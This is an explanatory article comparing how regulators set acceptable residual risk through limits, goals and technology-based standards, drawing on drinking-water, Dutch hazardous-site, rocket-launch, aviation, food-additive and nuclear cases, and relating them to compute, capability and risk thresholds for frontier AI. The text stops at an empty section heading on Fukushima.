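# Limits, goals and best-available-technology standards: how regulators set acceptable residual risk, and how such criteria could be worded for advanced AI

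## What is residual risk, and what are the three ways to set a criterion for it?

Residual risk is the risk that remains after an operator has put safety measures in place. A reactor inside a containment building can still release radioactive material, an airliner with duplicated controls can still crash, and treated drinking water still carries traces of industrial chemicals. Regulators have to decide how much of this risk is acceptable, and a risk criterion is a stated rule for deciding it. Such criteria take three main forms. A limit is a level of risk that nobody may lawfully exceed. A goal is a level to aim for, and an operator who misses it is expected to explain why or improve but has not broken the law. A technology-based standard requires operators to reduce risk as far as the available safety measures allow, without setting a level for the risk that remains. Developers and regulators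 of advanced AI models now face the same decision with far less experience to draw on.

### Hazard, risk and residual risk

A hazard is anything that can cause harm. A tank of chlorine gas at a waterworks is a hazard even if it never leaks. Risk brings in likelihood: Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, define it as the combination of the likelihood and the severity of harm. For the tank, to invent some figures, the risk might be a 1-in-100 chance each year of a leak that kills a neighbour. Suppose the operator now adds an automatic shut-off valve that fails one time in 100, and a scrubber, which neutralises escaping gas, that fails one time in ten. A neighbour dies only if the tank leaks and both devices fail:

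1/100 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1/100,000 per year

That last figure is the residual risk. The calculation is a very small probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which estimates accident frequency and harm from chains of possible failures. Analysts need such estimates because the worst accidents are too rare to count. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. If a single power cut could disable both the valve and the scrubber, the real risk would be much higher than 1 in 100,000.

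It also matters whether harm falls on one person or many at once. Individual risk is the yearly chance that the activity kills or harms one particular person, such as a tenant across the road. Societal risk is the yearly chance of an accident that harms many people at once, such as a gas cloud reaching a school. Two activities can have the same individual risk but very different societal risks. Imagine two plants with a thousand neighbours each. The first has a small leak once in a thousand years, which kills one neighbour at random. The second bursts once in a million years and kills all thousand. Both plants expose each neighbour to a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death and cause the same average number of deaths per year, but only the second can kill many people in one accident. Regulators who want to treat the two plants differently need more than one number. Koessler and colleagues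 find that regulatory criteria for deaths usually consist of several pairs of likelihood and severity, which an analyst can plot as a curve of frequency against number of deaths.

### Why someone has to say how much

Few regulators demand zero risk, because the only sure way to remove an activity's risk is to stop the activity, and people want electricity, flights and water. Removing one risk can also create another. Waterworks add chlorine to kill microbes, but disinfection leaves byproducts such as bromate, which raises the risk of cancer. The two risks cannot both be cut to zero, so the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) caps both the disinfectants and the byproducts. Its table of standards, the *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations*, records "convincing evidence" that water systems need a disinfectant to control microbes.

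A US appeals court held the EPA to the same point on 15 September 2026, when it threw out a rule that had prohibited most uses of methylene chloride, an industrial solvent. According to National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Vacates EPA's Methylene-Chloride Risk-Management Rule Under TSCA*, the judges stressed that the Toxic Substances Control Act is not a zero-risk statute and lets EPA restrict a chemical only as far as necessary to eliminate an unreasonable risk.

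Somebody must then decide where "unreasonable" begins, and no calculation settles that. The OECD and the UK's AI Security Institute brought nuclear, aviation and AI specialists together to discuss thresholds for AI. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that the participants agreed any answer to "how safe is safe enough?" involves value judgements, and added that a precise probability can hide those judgements.

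### One law with all three forms

The US Safe Drinking Water Act of 1974 uses the forms together. Its central provision, the U.S. Code's *National drinking water regulations*, directs EPA to publish a health goal for each contaminant it regulates. EPA must set the goal at a level that causes no known or anticipated harm to health, with an adequate margin of safety. The goal does not take cost into account and is not enforceable.

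Together with the goal EPA must issue something enforceable. Normally this is a maximum level, which the agency has to set as close to the goal as is feasible. Congress defined "feasible" with some care: EPA must look to the best treatment technology available, judge it by its performance in the field and not only in the laboratory, and take cost into account. For synthetic organic chemicals the Act even names a yardstick, granular activated carbon, and any technology that EPA calls the best must work at least as well. If the benefits of the resulting level would not justify its costs, EPA may in most cases choose a looser one. (British safety law builds cost into the operator's own duty, by asking for risk "as low as reasonably practicable".)

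The maximum level thus combines a technology standard with a limit. EPA derives it largely from what equipment can do, but the water company must keep the concentration in its water at or below that level. The regulation lists suitable technologies but cannot require the company to use any of them.

The remaining form is a treatment technique, which EPA may require instead of a maximum level when water systems cannot feasibly measure a contaminant. Systems that draw on rivers and lakes must remove or inactivate 99.99% of viruses and 99.9% of *Giardia lamblia*, an intestinal parasite. To do this, they must disinfect their water and also filter it, unless they meet criteria for avoiding filtration. EPA sets no figure for *Legionella*, the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease, because it believes that treatment good enough for viruses and *Giardia* will also control *Legionella*.

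PFOA and PFOS, two very durable industrial chemicals that EPA links to cancer and to liver and immune damage, show the gap between goal and limit. In 2024 EPA set the goal for each at zero and the limit at 4 parts per trillion. Water with 3 parts per trillion is therefore lawful, although the goal of zero implies that any amount carries some expected risk. The risk that remains when water meets the limit is the residual risk that the law accepts. Both figures are concentrations rather than probabilities of illness. EPA has already related dose to disease, so the water company only has to measure a concentration.

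Both limits still stood in early October 2026, but their deadline was in doubt. Under EPA's *Proposed PFOA and PFOS Compliance Extension Rule* (2026), announced on 18 May, water systems could ask for two more years to comply, until 2031. Comments closed on 20 July, and EPA had not finalized the rule. A system that gets the extension and has 12 parts per trillion or more in its water would have to take at least two interim measures. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Proposes Two New PFAS Rules* (2026) lists bottled water and household filters among them, but also leaflets and community outreach, so a system could apparently qualify without removing any of the chemical. At the same time, EPA proposed withdrawing its standards for several related chemicals. Utilities and industry have challenged the whole 2024 rule in court. The appeals court in Washington heard the case on 18 September 2026, according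 to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water*, and a commentator in National Law Review's *D.C. Court Hears Arguments on PFAS Drinking Water Limits* expects the PFOA and PFOS limits to survive.

### Form is not strictness

The drinking-water standards do not support ranking limits as the strictest form of criterion and technology standards as the most lenient.

| Contaminant | Health goal | What a water system must meet | Form |
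|---|---|---|---|
| Fluoride | 4.0 mg/L | 4.0 mg/L | limit, equal to the goal |
| Thallium | 0.0005 mg/L | 0.002 mg/L | limit, four times the goal |
| Arsenic | zero | 0.010 mg/L | limit, above a goal of zero |
| PFOA | zero | 0.0000040 mg/L | limit, above a goal of zero |
| *Giardia lamblia* | zero | 99.9% removal or inactivation | treatment technique |
| Viruses | zero | 99.99% removal or inactivation | treatment technique |

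The limit for fluoride equals its health goal, and the limit for thallium is four times its goal. The limits for arsenic and PFOA are above zero, although their goals are zero. The two treatment techniques allow ten times as large a share of *Giardia* through as of viruses.

One also cannot tell from the wording alone whether a limit or a technology standard permits more risk. Suppose a hypothetical river carries 10,000 virus particles per litre. A technology standard requiring treatment that removes 99.99% of them would leave one per litre. A limit of ten per litre would sound firmer but permit ten times as many. If a sewage spill raised the load to a million, the same treatment would leave 100 particles per litre and the operator would still comply, whereas the limit would force the operator to treat the water further or close the intake. The two rules are equally strict at a load of 100,000,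 and the limit is stricter only above that. This is because a technology standard fixes the effort, so the residual risk rises with the size of the hazard, while a limit caps the residual risk and lets the effort vary.

A rule can set a numerical limit based on what technology achieves rather than on what risk is acceptable. Under the US Clean Air Act, as EPA's *Setting Emissions Standards Based on Technology Performance* explains, the agency generally sets a numerical emission level and lets factories choose the equipment to meet it, but it usually bases the number on what available technology achieves. For existing major sources of toxic air pollution, it must require at least the performance that the best 12 percent of similar sources have already reached. Such a standard can be very demanding, but it does not include a finding that the remaining emissions are safe.

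### What any criterion has to settle

Whatever its form, a criterion means little until it answers five questions:

1. Risk to whom?
2. From what?
3. Over what period?
4. Estimated how?
5. What follows if someone misses it?

An average over the whole population can hide a group in danger. The Safe Drinking Water Act therefore requires EPA to specify each population its estimates cover, and to consider infants, pregnant women, the elderly and the seriously ill separately. Koessler and colleagues note that US oil and gas facilities have to meet stricter thresholds for people in schools, hospitals and prisons.

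The second question was central to the methylene chloride case. EPA had added together the risks from all uses of the chemical and judged it as a whole, but the court held that the agency must judge each use separately. On the same evidence, a chemical can pass when its uses are judged separately and fail when they are judged together, because several small risks may add up to a large one.

The period a criterion covers matters because averages can hide brief lapses. American aviation authorities state their figure for failures that would prevent a safe landing as one in a billion per hour of flight; the number would be quite different per year or per fleet. EPA's rule on turbidity (cloudiness, which indicates how well a filter is working) uses two periods. For common types of filtration, turbidity may never exceed 1 unit, which catches a single bad hour, and at least 95% of each month's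 samples must be at or below 0.3 units, which catches repeated poor performance.

An activity may meet a criterion on the central estimate of its risk but fail it on a cautious upper bound. The U.S. Code requires EPA to publish both estimates as far as practicable, along with each significant uncertainty, but a criterion that does not specify which estimate counts leaves the choice to whoever calculates the risk. Limits and goals differ on the last question, what happens when the criterion is exceeded, though the activity need not always stop. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a company that finds its estimated risk too high might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run further tests, before going ahead.

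### The vocabulary of AI thresholds

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level that exists at the time, so a model that qualifies today eventually won't. There are currently three kinds of threshold for these models, and each measures something different.

A compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, classifies general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) as posing "systemic risk" and puts extra duties on their providers. A capability threshold is based on what the model can do, such as give usable instructions for acquiring a biological weapon, and crossing it triggers stronger safeguards or a halt. Several leading developers have adopted such thresholds. A risk threshold sets the likelihood and severity of harm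 above which the risk is too high. In a template from Koessler and colleagues, the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points.

Compute is easy to measure, even early in development, but it is a poor guide to harm. Capabilities are a better guide, and developers can test for them, but the danger also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are, and how well society has prepared. Only a risk threshold addresses harm directly, but estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. Koessler and colleagues therefore propose using compute as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look, but not to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. Developers would then state a risk threshold, trace how a model could lead to harm, and work out the capability level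 at which the estimated risk would cross the threshold. They would rely mainly on that capability level in their daily decisions.

This resembles how EPA turns a judgement about disease into a concentration that a water company can measure. But the specialists whom the OECD page reports on pointed out that the step from capability to harm is hard to estimate for frontier models, because the models are new, constantly changing and usable for almost anything, and there are few past incidents to learn from. Some of the specialists answered that nuclear power was also new when its regulators began to discuss thresholds.

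The terms are not settled. OpenAI's 2023 safety framework used the term "risk thresholds" but defined them by what a model can do, without specifying a likelihood of harm. By the definitions above, they are capability thresholds.

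## How does a hard limit on risk work?

A limit is a pass-or-fail test with five parts: a metric (what the figure counts), the figure itself, a unit of exposure such as a year or a flight, a method of proof, and a consequence for anyone who exceeds the limit. The other four parts matter as much as the figure, which is what people mostly argue about.

### The Dutch limit for neighbours of hazardous sites

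A Dutch government decree, *Besluit externe veiligheid inrichtingen* (Staatsblad, 2004), limited the risk to people in homes and schools near refineries, chemical stores and filling stations that sell liquefied gas. It set the limit at a one-in-a-million chance per year that a hypothetical person who stayed at one spot outside the site day and night, without protection, would die as a direct result of an accident at the site involving a hazardous substance. Because this person never moves, each location has its own risk, which analysts can map. *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving, 2020), a guide for local officials, explains that they join points of equal risk into contours, much as they do for noise.

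The limit binds local authorities when they decide whether to grant a company a permit to open or alter a site, and when they decide where people may build. They may not allow a hospital, a school, a street of houses or a large office inside the one-in-a-million contour. They therefore enforce the limit by refusing proposals that exceed it, not by issuing fines. The decree's one temporary exception lets a planning decision tolerate a risk of ten in a million for three years if its conditions will bring the risk down to the limit by then.

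The decree uses the same figure as a goal, rather than a limit, for small offices, sports halls and scattered houses. It calls this a "guide value", which authorities have to observe as far as possible.

Analysts have little freedom in the calculation because, according to Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving, regulations and manuals prescribe the software, the choice of accident scenarios and the way to model the surrounding population. Some small installations need no calculation. For example, a filling station that sells little liquefied gas only has to keep a fixed distance from homes.

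The decree treats societal risk more gently. It defines this as the yearly chance that an accident kills at least 10, 100 or 1,000 people, and the authority must state it when giving reasons for a decision. The benchmark is an orientation value: one in 100,000 a year for 10 or more deaths, one in 10 million for 100 or more, and one in a billion for 1,000 or more. An accident that kills ten times as many people should thus be a hundred times rarer. In symbols, the yearly frequency F of accidents with N or more deaths should stay below

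F(N) = 10^-3 / N^2

Because this line is only an orientation value, a municipality may still approve a project above it. The Dutch might want that freedom if, for example, a developer plans a thousand flats just outside a plant's one-in-a-million contour. The flats change nobody's individual risk, but many more people could now die in the same explosion. A hard limit on societal risk would block the flats, or make the plant cut back because of neighbours who arrived after it.

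The Dutch measure of societal risk proved hard to use. An evaluation cited by Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving found that the concept and its curve did not match how officials and citizens think about danger. Planners also discussed safety too late, when a design already existed. The Environment and Planning Act, in force since 2024, keeps the individual limit but replaces the old assessment of societal risk with "attention areas", where a fire, an explosion or a toxic cloud could kill people indoors. The orientation value is still used in some places. In the province that includes the port of Rotterdam, a special rule on societal risk applies only to developments that would exceed that value, according to Provincie Zuid-Holland's *Handreiking externe veiligheid artikel 7.18* (2024).

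### The US limits for rocket launches

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial rocket launches. Under the regulation, eCFR's *Safety criteria*, an operator may start a flight only if it meets several limits at once:

- The expected number of casualties among the general public is no more than 1 in 10,000.
- No single member of the public has more than a one-in-a-million chance of becoming a casualty.
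- The chance that dangerous debris hits an aircraft is no more than one in a million.

An analyst finds the expected number of casualties by multiplying the casualties from each possible accident by that accident's probability and adding up the results. Ten thousand launches, each exactly at the limit, would cause one casualty on average. The individual limit is ten times looser for workers at neighbouring launch facilities.

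How strict a limit is also depends on which risks are counted together. An older edition of the *Code of Federal Regulations* allowed 30 expected casualties per million launches from debris, 30 from toxic gas and 30 from distant blast effects. A later version, LegalFix's *Section 417.107*, allowed 100 per million from all three together, as the present rule does. A launch with an expected 50 per million from debris and none from the other hazards would have failed the old test but passes the new one. Any launch that passed the old test would also pass the new one, because three hazards at 30 each total only 90.

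The limit applies to each launch separately, so the total permitted risk grows with the number of launches. If a site launches a hundred rockets a year and each exposes the same nearby resident to a one-in-a-million risk, the resident's yearly risk is about one in 10,000. That is a hundred times the Dutch figure, although the comparison is rough because the American metric counts serious injuries as well as deaths. Re-entry has its own limits, so a vehicle that goes up and comes back is allowed one amount of risk for launch and another for re-entry.

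Average risk can also be low even when a rare failure would be disastrous, so the regulation requires a further protection. The operator can fit a system that aborts the flight, agree with FAA that the vehicle has demonstrated enough reliability, or show that no reasonably foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.001 expected casualties if it happened. The last test does not take the failure's probability into account. FAA's *AC 450.101-1* describes an accepted way of passing this test, and operators may propose another that gives the same level of safety.

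Unlike the Dutch state, the FAA does not prescribe the whole calculation. The operator's analysis must be statistically valid, and its results must be consistent with evidence from past mishaps and tests, or more cautious. After each flight, the operator must compare the data with the assumptions in its analysis and resolve any conflict before the next flight. The FAA adopted this approach when it replaced many detailed prescriptions with performance-based rules, to give companies more freedom in how they comply.

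In principle, a rocket can't launch if its estimated risk to the public exceeds the limit. In December 2020, SpaceX asked the FAA for permission to exceed that limit during a test of SN8, a prototype of its Starship rocket. The FAA refused, but SpaceX launched anyway. The FAA then required the company to investigate the incident and review its safety culture.

### One in a billion per flight hour

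The best-known figure in aircraft design began with a rough guess about accidents. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces it to British authorities who were certifying Concorde in the 1960s. Their reasoning and its later extension had three steps:

1. Severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours, or 10^-6 per hour.
2. Roughly 10% of them came from faults in the design of aircraft systems, such as hydraulics or controls. Faults of this kind should therefore cause a severe accident no more than once in 10 million hours: 10^-6 × 0.1 = 10^-7.
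3. An aircraft has no more than about 100 different system failures that could be catastrophic. Shared equally, each gets 10^-7 / 100 = 10^-9, or one in a billion per flight hour.

The International Federation of Airworthiness illustrates the starting figure by comparing it with the length of a human life. A hundred years contain about 876,000 hours, so a passenger who spent an entire, very long life in flight could expect roughly one fatal accident.

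Step 3 divides the total allowed risk equally among an assumed 100 failure conditions. This was a practical necessity, because engineers cannot tell whether an aircraft meets the total until they have analysed all of its systems together, and the designer of the brakes needs a target before then. A European version of the guidance, *AMJ 25.1309*, describes the assumption of 100 failure conditions as arbitrary. The equal shares also ignore cost. One system might reach 10^-10 cheaply while another can reach 10^-9 only at great expense, but their designers cannot trade risk allowances. If an aircraft had 300 such conditions, each exactly at its share, the total risk would be three times the limit.

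The FAA keeps the figure of one in a billion because experience has been good, not because the original estimates were precise. The regulation requires that a catastrophic failure be "extremely improbable" and that no single failure cause it. The figure comes from FAA guidance on the first requirement, not from the regulation itself. A calculated probability up to three times higher can still pass, but a low one is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. Less severe failures may be more frequent. The figure is one in 10 million for "hazardous" conditions, which might kill a few people, and one in 100,000 for "major" ones, which might injure some.

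A small product of probabilities can conceal a weak safeguard. FAA's earlier rules did not prevent the approval of an aircraft with a hidden fault that could become catastrophic when a second failure occurred, as FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) acknowledges. An example in the guidance shows how. One fault has a 4-in-1,000 chance of being present unnoticed, because it can develop at any time during the 1,000 hours between checks. The other has a 1-in-4-million chance of occurring during a flight of two and a half hours:

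4/1,000 × 1/4,000,000 = 1/1,000,000,000

The pair of failures just meets the traditional figure but fails the 2024 rule, which allows at most a 1 in 1,000 probability that the hidden fault is present. The rule also limits the probability of the second failure once the first has occurred, so that an aircraft does not fly for weeks with little margin left.

The numerical limits do not cover some equipment. The FAA could not define meaningful probabilities for the many ways an evacuation can unfold, so it requires particular design features or reliability tests for emergency slides and lighting. The FAA also considers it infeasible to quantify mistakes by pilots and mechanics. Whether manufacturers can gather enough evidence to demonstrate a probability of one in a billion, even for hardware, is a separate question.

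| | Dutch hazardous sites | US rocket launches | Airliner systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | death of a person who never leaves one spot | expected casualties in total; chance of a casualty for one person | a failure that normally destroys the aircraft |
| Figure | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000; 1 in a million | 1 in a billion, as guidance |
| Unit of exposure | year, for one site | launch | flight hour, for one failure condition |
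| Proof | prescribed calculation or fixed distance | operator's own analysis, checked against experience | failure analysis and engineering judgement |
| If exceeded | no permit or no building | no launch | normally no approval of the design |

None of these figures caps a person's total risk. Someone who lives between two Dutch plants can face a risk of nearly two in a million, and an airline passenger's risk depends on weather, pilots and maintenance as well as on the aircraft's systems.

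### What a limit is good for, and where it goes wrong

The moral case for a limit is that it gives people equal protection. A regulator who only compared total costs with total benefits might leave three families beside a refinery at high risk, because moving a storage tank would cost more than the estimated value of their safety. A limit forbids this, however few people are affected. The Dutch decree only partly follows this principle. Where there are no more than two houses per hectare, the guide value applies instead of the limit, so a family on an isolated farm has weaker protection than a family in a street.

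Limits also make decisions predictable. A builder can check the risk map before buying land, and an engineer knows from the start how much duplication a system will need. Limits are also comparatively easy to enforce, since an official has to show only that the risk exceeds the limit, not that safer equipment existed, that the company could afford it, or that anyone was hurt. Koessler and colleagues add that choosing a threshold in advance makes it harder for a company with a finished product to persuade itself that whatever risk it has found must be acceptable.

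A hard limit gives operators no reason to reduce risk further once they meet it. A Dutch plant at 0.9 in a million, just below the limit, has no regulatory reason to install a cheap device that would halve its risk. Regulators usually address this by adding a duty to keep reducing risk, as British regulators do below their upper limits.

A sharp limit is a problem because it treats practically identical plants differently. If the limit is one in a million, a plant with an estimated risk of 0.9 in a million gets its permit and one with 1.1 does not, even though the uncertainty in such estimates is usually far larger than the difference between them. The three-year allowance in the Netherlands and the factor of three in aviation make the cutoff less abrupt, but each creates another cutoff a little beyond the first.

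When money depends on whether a risk estimate falls below a limit, people have an incentive to produce low estimates. If the limit is one in a million, an analyst who calculates 1.2 in a million has a motive to re-examine every cautious assumption, while one who calculates 0.8 does not. Koessler and colleagues count this incentive among the main arguments against risk thresholds for AI. The Dutch requirement to use prescribed software stops companies from choosing a model that gives them a low estimate, but it does not ensure that the prescribed model is accurate. The launch rule's comparison with past mishaps addresses accuracy more directly, provided there have been enough flights to compare.

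### The Delaney clause, a limit of zero

In US food law, legislators set one risk limit at zero. In 1958 Congress prohibited the approval of any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, and in 1960 it extended the prohibition to colourings. The provision, named after Representative James Delaney, does not let regulators consider the size of the dose, the size of the risk or the usefulness of the additive.

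This looked workable while chemists could detect only fairly large residues and knew few carcinogens. With better instruments and more animal tests, it came to apply to ever smaller risks. In 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed to ban saccharin, then the main artificial sweetener on the American market, after it caused bladder tumours in rats. Diabetics and dieters protested, and Congress suspended the ban before it took effect.

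FDA next tried to read an exception for trivial risks into the law. It had estimated the lifetime cancer risk from two cosmetic dyes at 1 in 9 million and 1 in 19 billion. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a federal appeals court accepted that the risks were tiny but ruled that Congress had left no exception. In 1992, another appeals court ruled the same way on pesticide residues in processed food. The National Research Council had warned in *Regulating Pesticides in Food* (1987) that the clause could keep out a new pesticide with a very small cancer risk while older, more dangerous ones stayed in use.

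In 1996 Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause and instead required a "reasonable certainty" that they do no harm. The clause still applies to additives and colourings. In January 2025 FDA used it to withdraw approval of Red No. 3 in food because the dye causes cancer in male rats, although the agency said the mechanism does not occur in humans. Manufacturers have until January 2027 to stop using the dye. The clause is almost perfectly predictable and enforceable as a limit, but it cannot separate a serious danger from a negligible one because it does not measure risk.

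### The limits that agencies used without announcing them

Where the clause did not apply, US agencies had more discretion, and their decisions show roughly how much risk they accepted. In *Cancer Risk Management*, Travis, Richter and colleagues (1987) reviewed 132 federal decisions on chemicals that cause cancer. They compared each chemical's estimated lifetime risk to the most exposed people, before any regulation, with what the agency decided.

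They found two levels, both of which depended on how many people the chemical affected. For small groups, agencies always acted when the lifetime risk was above about 4 in 1,000 and never when it was below about 1 in 10,000. For chemicals that reached the whole US population, they always acted above about 3 in 10,000 and never below 1 in a million. Between the two levels, agencies generally regulated only if saving a life would cost less than about $2 million.

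So the agencies behaved as though they had an upper limit, a level too low to bother with, and a range in between that was open to bargaining. They also tolerated much higher individual risks in small groups, which a uniform limit is meant to prevent. This was the practice in the 1970s and 1980s, and it does not show that the levels were right. Comparisons between limits also depend on the unit of time. Spread over 70 years, a lifetime risk of one in a million is about 1 in 70 million a year, which is far stricter than the Dutch limit of one in a million a year.

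### The Norwegian argument: should there be fixed limits, and who should set them?

Norway's regulations, unusually, require companies with offshore oil and gas platforms to have risk criteria but leave much of the choice of numbers to them. A company might, for instance, set a limit of 10 worker deaths per 100 million hours of exposure. For someone who spends 3,000 hours a year on a platform, that is a yearly risk of death of 3 in 10,000.

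Aven and Vinnem (2005), in *On the use of risk acceptance criteria in the offshore oil and gas industry*, reviewed more than twenty years of this practice and proposed dropping such criteria. They argued that engineers focused on calculating whether a design met the number and, once it did, had little reason to look for a better one. They also doubted that the estimates could support such mechanical use, since a calculated probability depends on the analysts' knowledge and assumptions. They wanted companies to compare alternative designs, including their costs and uncertainties, and managers to take responsibility for the choice.

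Abrahamsen and Aven (2008) later raised a more theoretical objection in *On the consistency of risk acceptance criteria with normative theories for decision-making*. They argued that fixed criteria can violate the independence axiom of expected-utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. Under this theory, a decision-maker should weight the value of each outcome by its probability and choose the option with the highest total. The independence axiom requires that if you prefer A to B, you still prefer A when both are mixed in the same way with some third possibility.

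A hypothetical case shows how a hard limit can conflict with expected-utility theory. A company allows a yearly accident probability of at most 1 in 10,000. Project A is very profitable but has a probability of 2 in 10,000, while project B earns little and has a probability of 0.5 in 10,000, so the company has to choose B. Now suppose the government will toss a coin and, if it lands tails, cancel whichever project the company has chosen. Before the toss, A's accident probability is only 1 in 10,000, so A meets the limit and the company switches to it for the profit. But the toss affects both projects equally, so it gives the company no reason to switch. In expected-utility theory, a large enough benefit can always make up for a slightly higher probability of a finite harm, but a hard limit never allows this.

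A defender of limits can accept the logic but deny that it matters. The theory describes how a single decision-maker should weigh gains and losses, but here a company profits from the risk and its neighbours may die from it. A limit restricts what one party may impose on another, and is meant to hold even when total value would be higher without it. The defender can also argue that the theory needs honest estimates of probability and value, while a company in a hurry may produce estimates that suit its plans. A fixed rule that sometimes blocks a good project can then do better than case-by-case calculation, especially if a regulator can grant exceptions.

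Both answers work much better for a limit that somebody else has set. A company that writes its own criterion can choose one that its design already meets, which gives workers and neighbours little protection against the company's interests. Abrahamsen and Aven themselves reached this conclusion in *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities and not the industry?* (2012). An accident at sea also harms fisheries, coasts and public finances, and the operator does not bear all of these losses, so society will want a stricter criterion than the one that is best for the company. This is compatible with Aven's earlier scepticism, since one can doubt that fixed criteria are useful and still think that the authorities should write any that exist.

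Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, compared nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines, and found that government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk and companies have to prove that they meet it. For AI, Koessler and colleagues also regard regulators as the most legitimate body to set risk thresholds, though they encourage companies to start experimenting with their own. The argument for letting industry set the limit is that operators know their installations better than officials do. That is a good reason to let operators choose the safety measures and do the analysis, as the launch rule does, but a weaker reason to let them set the limit, because operators don't learn from running an installation how much danger other people should accept.

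## How does a safety goal work?

Missing a safety goal, unlike exceeding a limit, doesn't break the law, so a regulator can set a goal stricter than it could enforce. The difficulty is knowing how much the goal should count in a particular decision. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, has faced this problem since it adopted safety goals in 1986.

### Two goals and two numbers

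A reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. White (2024), in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, recounts that the presidential inquiry into the accident led the NRC to write down its safety philosophy. The resulting policy statement has two goals in words:

- People near a nuclear plant should bear no significant additional risk to life and health.
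- The risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of other viable ways of generating electricity, and should not add significantly to society's other risks.

The Commission set the threshold for "significant" at 0.1% in two quantitative health objectives. The first covers prompt deaths, which follow soon after a large dose of radiation. A neighbour's risk of such a death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of Americans' risk of dying in all other accidents. Under the second, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

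With a yearly background risk of about 5 in 10,000 for fatal accidents and 2 in 1,000 for fatal cancers, the objectives come to:

Prompt death: 5/10,000 × 0.001 = 5/10,000,000 per year

Fatal cancer: 2/1,000 × 0.001 = 2/1,000,000 per year

The first figure is half the Dutch limit for neighbours of hazardous sites. But the Dutch limit applies to someone who never leaves one spot, whereas the NRC averages the risk over the people who live within about a mile of the plant. For cancer, the NRC averages the risk over everyone within ten miles.

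According to White, the Commission stated that exceeding 0.1% would not in itself amount to a significant additional risk. It wanted a level so low that nobody living near a reactor would have special cause for concern. It also refused to call any death from a nuclear plant "acceptable".

The numerical objectives fit the first goal better than the second. Both average risk over individuals, so a plant with a thousand neighbours faces the same test as one with a million, although an accident at the second could kill far more people. The second goal compares nuclear power with coal or gas, but neither objective does. Because the objectives are percentages of other risks, they would loosen if more Americans died in car crashes.

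### Damaged cores as a substitute for deaths

Nobody can check the objectives by counting deaths. Suppose 100,000 people live within ten miles of a plant. About 200 of them would die of cancer each year without the plant, and the cancer objective allows the plant to add 0.2 deaths a year, or one every five years. That is far too small to detect against the normal variation in the yearly total. If 1,000 people live within a mile, the objective for prompt deaths allows one in 2,000 years.

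The alternative is to calculate the risk, but a full calculation has to follow each possible accident from the first equipment failure through the melting of the fuel, the escape of radioactive material, the weather, the evacuation and the doses people receive. NRC staff therefore use substitutes that let them stop earlier in the chain. In a discussion paper on risk metrics, they describe core damage frequency, the yearly probability of an accident that severely damages the fuel, as the usual substitute for the cancer objective. The substitute for the prompt-death objective is large early release frequency, the yearly probability that a lot of radioactive material escapes before people nearby have evacuated.

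The staff's figure for core damage is 1 in 10,000 per year, and their customary figure for a large early release is 1 in 100,000. Dividing each objective by its substitute shows what the substitution assumes:

Cancer: 2/1,000,000 ÷ 1/10,000 = 2%

Prompt death: 5/10,000,000 ÷ 1/100,000 = 5%

A plant that just meets the core damage figure also meets the cancer objective if core damage would give the average person within ten miles no more than a 2% chance of a fatal cancer. Likewise, a plant that just meets the large early release figure also meets the prompt death objective if such a release would give the average person within a mile no more than a 5% chance of prompt death. The staff regard these substitutes as conservative for reactors cooled by ordinary water, so a plant that meets them should do better than the objectives require. White lists two more substitutes: a frequency of one in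 a million per year for any large release, and a 1-in-10 chance that the containment fails once the core is damaged.

Like EPA's conversion of a cancer risk into a concentration in water, these figures apply only to the hazard they were derived from. According to White, the staff based them on a water-cooled reactor producing 2,441 megawatts of heat and on an accident in which the release bypasses the containment building. A 5-megawatt microreactor contains so much less radioactive material that the same figures could be needlessly strict. In some molten-salt reactors the fuel is liquid during normal operation, so it is unclear what "core damage" would mean.

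### A goal without direct legal force

Under US law, the NRC may license a reactor only if it has reasonable assurance of "adequate protection" for the public. Congress did not define the phrase, and the Commission has declined to do so. The Commission presumes that a plant provides adequate protection if it complies with all NRC regulations.

In June 1990 the Commission directed its staff to use the safety goals generically and not for specific licensing decisions. NRC's *Alternative Approaches Considered for Selected Topics* reproduces the direction, which ruled out treating the goals as the missing definition of adequate protection. Adequate protection would remain a case-by-case finding about a particular plant and site, with no fixed relation to the goals. The staff could therefore assess whether the regulations as a whole produced reactors that met the goals, but could not refuse a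 licence because one plant's calculated risk was twice the objective.

This separation made it safer to publish ambitious numerical goals. Estimates of reactor risk were very uncertain, and without the separation, opponents of a plant could have gone to court with an unfavourable calculation. The separation also meant that a plant with a favourable calculation still had to meet the ordinary rules.

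The separation weakened as risk assessment improved. From 1989, applicants using a new licensing procedure had to submit a probabilistic risk assessment. By 1999 the agency had issued guidance on using such assessments to support changes at individual plants. NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* is the current version. Reviewers compared plant risks with the health objectives as one factor among several. The Commission never withdrew its direction to keep the goals out of specific decisions, but this practice is hard to reconcile with it.

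### What the goals did after Fukushima

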